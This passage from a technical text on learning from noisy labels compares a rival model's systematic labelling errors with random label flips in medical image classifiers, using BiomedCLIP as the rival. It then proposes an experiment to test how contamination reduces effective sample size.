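None of these experiments draws false samples from a rival hypothesis, and neither does the mimic attack in federated learning, which copies genuine updates. The closest test is in Xu, James and Ryu's *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which wasn't about attacks. They trained classifiers for medical images on a few labels from experts and many more from BiomedCLIP, a general model for biomedical images and text. BiomedCLIP acts as a rival hypothesis because its labels match the experts' on some images and differ on others. For comparison, they flipped labels at random at the same overall rate. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

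| Images | AUC with rival labels, compared with random flips | Number of expert labels above which rival labels do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 0.09–0.11 lower | about 100 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 0.08–0.20 lower | 20–50 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 0.03–0.04 higher | 250–500 |

On the first two sets, false labels from a rival did more damage than random ones. Suppose there are 100 expert labels and 1,000 from a rival that is wrong on 20% of images. Among the images that the rival gets wrong, about 20 labels are true and 200 are false, so the learner adopts the rival's mistakes. If 20% of labels are instead flipped at random, true labels remain the majority for every kind of image, and the errors average out with more data. When the rival's labels dominated, six classifiers with 8 to 89 million parameters all had an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865 on the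 tissue images, so a larger network did not lower the error floor that these labels create.

Chest X-rays are an exception because BiomedCLIP had only separated normal images from abnormal ones, while the task had 15 categories. Its coarse answers still contained some information about many of those categories, and random flips destroyed that information.

This is good evidence that a rival's labels can be worse than random ones, but it does not test the factor (1 − 2ε)². Where BiomedCLIP was wrong, it was wrong every time, so with few expert labels, far more than half of the labels there were false. The theory of the swap applies when that fraction is below one half.

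A direct test would start with two labelling rules that disagree on a set of images. The experimenter would give each of those images the rival rule's label with probability ε, say 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, train models on several data-set sizes n, and measure their accuracy on fresh images where the rules disagree. The experimenter would also train models on clean subsets of many sizes. The effective sample size is the size of the clean subset that gives the same accuracy, and it could be compared with (1 − 2ε)²n and with the milder prediction, (1 − ε)n. The task must be hard enough that more clean data still improves accuracy, unlike the film-review task.

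High contamination rates would make the test easier. With n = 10,000 disputed images and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give effective sample sizes of 6,400 and 9,000. If error shrinks as slowly as the loss did in the translation experiment, the predicted errors would differ by only 9%, which variation between training runs could hide. At ε = 0.3, the formulas give 1,600 and 7,000, and the errors would differ by 45%.
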